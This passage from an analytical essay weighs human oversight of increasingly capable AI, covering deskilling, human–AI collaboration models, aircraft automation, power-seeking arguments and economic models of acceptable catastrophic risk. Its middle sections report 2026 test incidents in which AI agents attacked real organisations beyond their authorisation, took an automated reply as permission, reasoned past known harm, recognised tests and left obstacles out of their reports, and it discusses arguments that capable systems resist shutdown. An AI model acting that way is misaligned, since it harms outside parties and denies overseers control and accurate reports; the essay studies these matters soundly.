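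A fall of six percentage points could mean missed growths and, later, some cancers. But the study, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the fall may be due to tiredness rather than lost skill. The study is a good reason to look for loss of skill elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large that loss is.

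Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They cite reports that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also warn that careless approvals could reinforce the behaviour that people failed to check, because developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from older automation or chatbots. They recommend deliberately pausing the agent's work, rotating overseers, and having people practise to keep up their skills.

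Practice cannot prepare anyone to take over a task that no person could ever do. Whether that matters depends on what happens when the machine stops. Biologists who switch off a program that predicts protein structures lose only its predictions, but if engineers switch off a program that balances a power grid, someone or something else has to balance the grid within seconds. Being able to stop a machine gives people control only if stopping is safe or they have a fallback, which may be a simpler machine.

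### When the machine does better alone

Adding a person can make decisions worse as well as slower. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who estimates an unknown quantity with advice from a machine. Each has evidence, which is more precise the less it scatters around the truth. If τ₀ is the precision of what anyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the machine's, then the expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + h) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + a) for the machine alone.

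Some of their evidence may be the same, as when a doctor and a program look at the same X-ray. Let λ be the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. The person in the model ignores this overlap and takes the machine's agreement as independent confirmation, so the shared evidence counts twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. If T = τ₀ + h + a, the person's expected error with the machine's help is

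1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is the error without overlap, and the second is the error that overlap adds. If τ₀ and h are both 1 and a quarter of the machine's evidence overlaps with the person's, the expected errors are as follows.

| Machine's precision (a) | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine, ignoring overlap | Person with machine, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
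| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.245 |

Once the machine's precision exceeds about 2.56, it does better alone than with the person. Amin and colleagues show that such a threshold exists whenever the machine's evidence partly overlaps with the person's and the person ignores the overlap. If more than half of the machine's evidence overlaps, advice from a weak machine makes the person do worse than they would alone. With the numbers above, if more than three-quarters overlaps, the two together never do better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

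The threshold depends entirely on the assumption about human error. A person who allows for the overlap never does worse with the machine than the machine does alone, however capable it becomes. Amin and colleagues therefore expect that training, or a display that separates new evidence from what the person already knows, would raise the threshold. Their model also assumes that the person knows exactly how accurate the machine is but never learns about the overlap from experience. The last row of the table shows that even an ideal person adds little to a very capable machine, so better training may help little once machines are that capable.

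*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

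In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. The hotel review result fits the model's prediction that adding a person can make a stronger AI less accurate, but it doesn't show that correlation neglect is the reason, because people who trusted themselves too much would produce much the same result.

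Both the model and most of these experiments measure average performance, which is a poor guide to whether someone should be able to stop the machine. Suppose that over 10,000 decisions a supervisor adds 20 ordinary errors, each doing 1 unit of harm, but removes a one-in-ten chance of a failure that would do 1,000 units. She makes the average decision slightly less accurate but reduces the total expected harm by 80 units. The model also assumes that the machine's advice honestly reflects its evidence, so it leaves out dishonest advice, which people would most need to overrule.

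Asking people about only some cases can avoid part of the loss. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. The machine acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. But the person never sees the cases in which the machine is confident but wrong.

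### Two aircraft systems that overrule the pilot

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up sharply and hands control back. It has saved at least ten pilots, some of whom had passed out from the force of a tight turn. Those unconscious pilots could not supervise the system, and it would not have saved them if it had needed their approval.

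Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to its 737 MAX airliner to make it handle like older 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

MCAS and the F-16 system both overrule the pilot within seconds. But MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one false reading was enough to trigger it. It also acted again after the pilots had corrected it, while the F-16 system makes one manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The F-16's pilots knew about their system and could override it, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew did not know what was overriding them.

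The second crew knew how to stop MCAS but still crashed, because they lacked the time and strength to undo what it had already done. After the first crash, Boeing had told airlines how to cut power to the motor that MCAS used. The pilots did so, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand, which is the part of the tail that MCAS had moved. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

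The consequences of a mistake also differed. When the F-16 system acts without need, the aircraft usually climbs, which is rarely dangerous except near other aircraft, whereas MCAS made the aircraft dive when it acted without need close to the ground. The F-16 system's engineers ranked avoiding harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third, which meant they would rather miss a rescue than cause an accident.

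Two cases from such different kinds of flying cannot show how much each difference mattered, but Boeing's repairs are further evidence. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Neither system had much general ability, and MCAS was the simpler of the two. It was dangerous because it combined control over the tail with poor evidence about when to use it.

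### Separating capability from control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that more capability need not mean less control. Engineers had long ranked systems on a single scale from full human control to full automation, so any gain in automation counted as a loss of control. Shneiderman treats control and automation as separate dimensions. A bicycle has high human control and little automation, and an airbag has the reverse. A digital camera has a lot of both, because it sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer decides what to photograph and can change the settings.

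According to Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Shneiderman is among those who criticize the idea that AI should be a teammate, arguing that people may lose control over it. Xu accepts collaboration with AI as long as people keep the final authority.

Shneiderman is right that a designer can often increase both automation and human control. But the camera is a favourable example, because its owner can see at once whether a picture is bad, delete it and take another. At the software company, people could keep full control over the code only by reading it, which would have used up some of the time the AI saved. Automation doesn't rule out human control, but control usually reduces the gain when that gain comes from speed or volume.

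Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reply differently in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that danger comes from a system's power to affect the world, not from its capability. A chess program that beats every champion is harmless because it can only move pieces. Boeing's MCAS software could do very little, but it was dangerous because it controlled part of an airliner's tail. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can manage capable systems much as they manage other risky technology, for example by giving each system only the access it needs and installing automatic cut-offs.

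This is sound advice, and following it doesn't require anyone to understand how a system works. But a system's capability affects how much power it has. People give more access to systems that do good work, since a system that can run a company's accounts saves little if someone else must make every payment. A system skilled at finding software flaws may also gain access that nobody gave it, as AI agents did in several incidents in 2026.

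Competition makes it harder to withhold access. Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 while both have people review their AI's work. If one drops review and the other keeps it, the first earns 14 and the second earns 5. If both drop it, each earns 8, because the extra errors cost more than the time saved brings in. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by dropping review, so both end up with 8 instead of 10. If courts, customers or regulators made a firm without review pay 5, it would earn 9 or 3 instead of 14 or 8, and both firms would keep their reviewers.

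Narayanan and Kapoor expect such costs to appear, since businesses have little use for AI that they cannot control. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fallen behind. That example depends on crashes being public and easy to count. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average code change took longer and cost more in AI tools as human review declined, but the rates of undone changes and follow-up fixes stayed flat, so neither rate gave managers a reason to restore review. He and colleagues also mention that another company, Coinbase, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The same difficulty applies to Shneiderman's designs, because a firm can remove a control that slows its product as easily as add one.

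Law can change these incentives. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for harm without the ability to prevent it. A rule requiring only a person's approval would do little to change a firm's choice, because approving without comment takes a few seconds.

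## Whether greater ability makes unwanted aims more dangerous

When people can neither check a system's work nor stop it in time, they have to rely on its aims. Good performance directly shows only ability, which is one of the three grounds of trust. The argument for trust assumes that the system pursues what people intend (T5), while the argument for fear assumes that it may not (F3) and that this mismatch does more harm the more capable and powerful the system is (F4).

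### Wiener's philosopher and his war game

Wiener saw a contradiction in slavery. A master wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him but also obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He wrote that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their owners. He feared that machines would likewise come closer to dominating people as they became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level.

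The comparison between machines and enslaved people is weakest on motive. Enslaved people resisted because slavery frustrated their own wishes, not because they were intelligent, though intelligence may have helped them resist. A machine with no interests of its own would lack that motive, so it could in principle be both very intelligent and entirely obedient.

But Wiener's philosopher could dominate his master without disobeying him. A master who can't judge advice will follow it, so even a loyal adviser makes the decisions. The same is true of a machine with no interests of its own. Orders are also incomplete. A manager who tells an assistant to cut travel costs won't list every saving she would object to, and the more work she hands over, the more of these choices the assistant has to make.

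An assistant that follows its orders exactly can also be dangerous. Wiener expected that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them to train it. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins the game but sacrifices everything the country cares about, even its survival.

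Suppose a game gives a point for each enemy base destroyed and takes none away for cities lost at home. A weak program finds a plan that scores 10 and loses no cities. A stronger program also finds a plan that scores 12 but loses every city, and picks it. Both programs have the same aim, but only the stronger one causes harm, because the weaker one isn't good enough at the game to find the higher-scoring plan.

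### The argument in three premises

Later writers turned worries like these into a general argument.

A1. A system's ability does not determine its aims.

A2. Many different aims give a capable system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

A3. The more able a system is, the more effectively it can do these things.

A4. Therefore an unwanted aim is more dangerous in a more able system.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, which is useful whatever the goal is.

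In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for fear relies on two meanings of intelligence. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to overpower humanity, and that general intelligence should include the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for the narrower skill of choosing means. One reply is that a system can examine its goal and still keep it, since it would judge the goal by standards it already has. People also disagree about what is worth doing, even after thinking hard about it.

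I. J. Good's homing missiles, which pursue a target without any feelings about it, fit the thesis well. But A1 is only a claim that any aim is possible. Developers don't pick a system's aims at random, and A1 gives no estimate of how often training produces a bad one.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for A2 in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that a robot whose only goal is to play good chess will resist being turned off unless its designers take precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that some of the same means are useful for very different final goals.

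In a simple model, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among n others. If we know nothing about its aims, each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it prefers to stay on with probability n/(n + 1). If n is nine, that probability is 90 per cent. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result of this kind.

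The model treats the system's aims as random and assumes that the system reliably gets the outcome it prefers. J. Dmitri Gallow relaxed the second assumption in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that a rational agent with random desires leans towards actions that preserve those desires, leave less to chance and give it more choices later. He found no such leaning towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the case for expecting catastrophe is weak at best.

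Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources or continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints. It doesn't follow, they add, that every capable system must seek power. This seems right, and it means that A2 has to be tested on particular systems. A defender of A2 can answer Gallow that real aims aren't random. An agent with a long and difficult task often needs more access, money or time to finish it.

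The usual objection to A3 is that a capable system can do little without access. Sienicki and Sienicki use this distinction between capability and power to reject the simple inference that more capable AI is more dangerous. Another objection is that more capable systems may understand instructions better and so misbehave less often. Even if both objections are right, more capable systems may not be safer.

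### Rarer misconduct can do more harm

The expected harm from misconduct on a task is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose a system misbehaves on 1 per cent of tasks and does 100 units of harm each time, so the expected harm is 1 unit per task. Its successor misbehaves on only 0.5 per cent of tasks, but does four times as much harm each time. The expected harm doubles to 0.005 × 400 = 2 units per task. If people also trust the successor with three times as many tasks, the total expected harm is six times as high.

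If each case of misbehavior does k times as much harm, the rate of misbehavior has to fall below 1/k of its old value before the average harm per task falls. But harm does not necessarily grow with ability. A better translation program that misbehaves may do no more damage than a worse one, and people can often limit the damage by limiting access.

OpenAI's recent models come close to the first half of this example. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, reports results from simulated programming work. The most serious misconduct, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, was about half as common in GPT-6 Astra as in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder misconduct was almost exactly as common in both. For serious misconduct, Astra is therefore safer per task only if each case does less than about twice as much harm as a case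 from Sol.

Nobody has measured that factor, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured part of what it depends on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models had to take over the simulated network of a well-protected company. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

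The test overstates what the models could do to a real company. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, the older model failed under the same conditions, so an Astra model could probably do more harm than the older one if it pursued an unwanted aim.

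### The incidents of 2026

In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions. AISI had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it had tested. Within eight months, models from two leading developers had attacked real organisations without permission.

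In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and opened non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

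Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, took most of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

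These events support a modest version of A2. Mythos 5 turned to a real software project after its first attempts at the assigned task failed, so it treated access nobody had given it as a means to finish the job. The events are weaker evidence about shutdown or any aim beyond the task.

The conditions also made misconduct more likely. All these tests asked the models to break into something, so the misconduct was attacking the wrong target. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) notes that OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards to measure what they could do. In AISI's test, according to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* explains that its testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it. A model that believes it is in a simulation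 has some excuse for treating a real company as part of the exercise.

Anthropic also searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed them and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. This suggests such conduct is very rare, at least if Claude is good at recognising it in the work of other Claude models. But we can't estimate how much harm to expect from rarity alone.

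A later inquiry ruled out the excuse that Mythos 5 did not know its target was a real person outside the test. AISI gave the model a summary of what it had done so far in the July incident and let it continue. When researchers rewrote the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When they asked whether going ahead would do harm, the model often said yes and went ahead anyway.

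AISI also saw the model mistake real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. If the model had simply been confused, it should sometimes have made both mistakes. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from the same company.

Anthropic ran its own replays, starting from a point in a run that had already gone wrong. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Because the run had already gone wrong, the 83 per cent is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. The comparison between models is more informative, though a single situation can't show whether ability caused the difference.

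### What AISI's simulations compared

AISI later simulated such situations, with no real system at risk, and tested three OpenAI models in them before GPT-6 Astra's release. It counted how often each model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
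| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The newest model's rate is more than four times its predecessor's, but greater ability alone could explain the whole gap. A model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds, so the rate depends on both its aims and its ability. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each tried in 30 per cent of runs. If Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent, they would complete attacks in about 6 and 29 per cent of runs respectively.

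It probably doesn't, since AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attack activities in general at a higher rate. The distinction matters little for estimating harm, but a developer needs to know whether to work on what the model tries to do or on what it can reach.

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the model to listed local systems, the model still occasionally completed an attack on targets outside that list.

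The safeguards meant to block such attacks were off here as well. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could bias the result either way, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody will be hurt, or behave better if it suspects a test.

### Evidence that newer models behave better

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims nearly the opposite of what AISI found. It reports that in realistic browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions nobody wanted, such as making unauthorised payments or deleting data, and was harder for outsiders to mislead with instructions hidden in web pages and documents. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI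 found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Both sets of results can be accurate, because a model may behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. The LessWrong post notes that in OpenAI's figures, the rate of misbehavior fell from about half to zero on some tests, including one in which outside agents gave misaligned instructions on a message board. In realistic work settings, the new model misbehaved only two to three times less often. The post argues that OpenAI had trained away particular known failures without removing their cause.

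That reading is plausible, but the post goes too far in claiming that the pattern is hard to explain any other way. Real work may contain more borderline cases, which are harder to eliminate. OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead almost two months later. Meanwhile, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

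This episode counts against the idea that each new model follows its limits better than the last. The developer also noticed a fault and accepted a delay because of it, which is some evidence that T4 can hold. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. If misconduct stayed about as common while the model became almost three times as fast at taking over a network, expected harm has more likely risen than fallen, unless stronger safeguards made up the difference.

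The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores hide a decline, because these tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them. He may be right, but the scores can't show how large any decline is.

Some evidence for better conduct avoids this problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, and the models could not reliably tell the test material from real use. But the models date from 2025, before the incidents.

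Anthropic rated misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as "low". Such a rating can reflect only what testers have seen so far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that an earlier Anthropic model showed its most worrying behaviour only after a 24-hour review, once staff were using it under monitoring. Long tasks on a network are hard to test in a day. Outside testers also have little time. Axios cites an estimate that their time with a model before launch has shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days.

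### Wrong aims or a hot mess

In the argument for fear, an AI system consistently pursues the wrong aim. But AI systems also fail in ways that serve no aim, and how much A2 matters depends partly on which kind of failure becomes more common with ability. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He had one group of people rank animals, humans, organisations and machines by intelligence and another group rank them by coherence. The second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent.

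Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this on language models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, so a model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Variance is how much its answers differ from run to run, and it accounts for most of the error when a model picks a different wrong option each time. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance.

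This share rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on every kind of task Hägele and colleagues tried. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so they also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were again less consistent, though about as accurate. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

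Critics on LessWrong thought that this conclusion went well beyond the results. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM points out that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, since a model with a very high share can still pursue goals that people don't want. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that other explanations also fit the experiments. Even on a single question, for example, a model may reason for longer because it is unsure, which would make the longer reasoning a symptom of its inconsistency.

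The researchers conceded in the comments on RobertM's critique that some of their wording had overstated the implications for alignment. They had measured whether a model makes the same errors across repeated runs, not whether its actions within one run are consistent with each other. They still hold that it is better for a model's errors to vary, since any unwanted goal would then differ between copies.

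The two meanings of coherence give different results for the attacks of 2026. Suppose a model attacks with probability p in a given situation, and the right result is no attack. If an attack scores 1 and no attack scores 0, the bias is p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is p² + p(1 − p) = p, so the share due to variance is 1 − p. For Mythos 5, which attacked in 83 per cent of replays, that share is 17 per cent, so its failure counts as mostly coherent. If all of GPT-6 Astra's runs had started from one situation, its attack rate of 29.2 per cent would give a share of 71 per cent, and its failure would count as mostly incoherent. Yet each completed attack took a series of actions that worked together towards one result. This measure counts any rare misconduct as incoherent, even when it is purposeful.

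The measure is more useful for choosing a remedy. If a model gives a wrong answer at random 10 per cent of the time, taking the majority of three independent runs cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent. If it is always wrong on the same 10 per cent of cases, repeating the question does not help. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining answers reduces variance but not bias. They add that this is impractical for actions in the world, because people usually can't undo them and try again.

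They also make an exception for training goals that differ from what people want. As models become more capable, both their random errors and their departures from the training goal should shrink, leaving the gap between that goal and the intended one. Wiener's war-game machine has this fault. As it improved, it would pursue the wrong goal more consistently and so lose the country more reliably.

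## Economic models that set gains against the risk of catastrophe

A dangerous system may still be worth using if it does enough good, so the argument for fear also needs F5, the premise that the gains from beyond-human tasks do not make up for the risk. Economists and philosophers have examined this premise for the largest possible gains and for existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Their models can help people work out how much risk would be worth accepting under given assumptions, but not how dangerous AI is. The acceptable risk ranges from almost none to 97 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

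### How long to run a dangerous machine

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built two such models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the first, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g while people use it, but each year of use has a probability δ of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to use it. Their chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and if they survive, their consumption rises permanently from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

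Let u(c) be the utility of a year of life at consumption c, with death counted as zero. People want to make e^(−δT)u(c) as large as possible. Another year of AI raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g·c·u′(c). The same year brings a probability δ of losing u(c). It is best to stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal:

δ·u(c) = g·c·u′(c), or u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ

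The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today, since a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a year.

Suppose g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, so that g/δ is 10. At first, another year of AI adds 10 per cent of a year's consumption but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is 6 per cent, so people should use AI. As they get richer, a year of life rises in value relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth 10 times a year's consumption. If δ is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent from the start, and they should stop at once.

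How soon the value of life reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With today's consumption set to 1, utility u(c) and the value of a year of life both equal 6 + ln c. They reach 10 when ln c is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10 per cent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent.

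When the coefficient is 2, each doubling of c adds half as much utility as the one before. Utility is then u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, after only 4.5 years.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

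### Why wealth alone justifies little risk

The large difference between the first two rows comes from a ceiling on utility. With a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however much people consume. Infinite wealth would therefore make a year of life only a sixth better. If people would otherwise stay as they are, they should accept a one-off risk x in return for infinite wealth only if 7(1 − x) is more than 6, so x must be below 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

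Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1.

The ceiling is still an assumption, since it concerns lives nobody has yet lived. A rich person in 1900 could not buy antibiotics at any price, so an estimate made then of how much better money could make life would have left out much of what people now buy. This objection is strongest for goods that keep people alive, which Jones treats separately.

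### Lives saved and lives risked

In Jones's second model, people take the risk only once, when they launch AI. If they survive, consumption grows faster from then on, and mortality may fall as well. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive at each future date and gives later dates less weight. With a risk aversion of 2, total welfare is proportional to

W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

Here r is the discount rate on future welfare, which in Jones's main case is the yearly mortality rate plus one percentage point. Launching is worthwhile if the risk x is small enough that (1 − x) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it.

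| Scenario | Yearly mortality | Yearly growth | W | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 2% | 325 | |
| AI raises growth | 1% | 10% | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 1% | unlimited | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI raises growth and halves mortality | 0.5% | 10% | 458 | 29.0% |

In Jones's model, halving mortality would justify accepting far more extinction risk than infinite wealth would. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because people lose years of life if AI kills them and gain years if it cures them. Extra consumption counts for less because the utility people get from it has an upper limit.

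If people in the first model face an ordinary yearly mortality rate m as well as the yearly extinction risk δ, their chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters. An AI system that added 0.4 percentage points of yearly extinction risk but removed 0.5 points of ordinary mortality would raise each person's chance of survival.

The result depends on the assumption that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a benefit that is so far only promised. It does not depend much on the exact degree of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 3, the assumption raises the acceptable risk from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent.

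### Paying to make AI safer

Neither model includes spending to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks what safety is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if people give no weight to future generations.

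In the main case of his January 2025 draft, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years and that spending can remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them and zero in 33 per cent.

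These figures look too high. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' GDP, but by Jones's estimate, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The draft's calculation seems to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years are counted, the best level of spending in the main case is zero, and it becomes positive only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent.

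Jones's broader conclusion is better supported at higher risks. With the same assumptions but a risk of 5 per cent, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year. The case for spending 1 per cent of GDP is therefore sound for people who think the risk is several per cent and can be reduced, or who give some weight to future generations. It is weaker than the draft suggests for people who think the risk is 1 per cent.

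### Where the 97 per cent comes from

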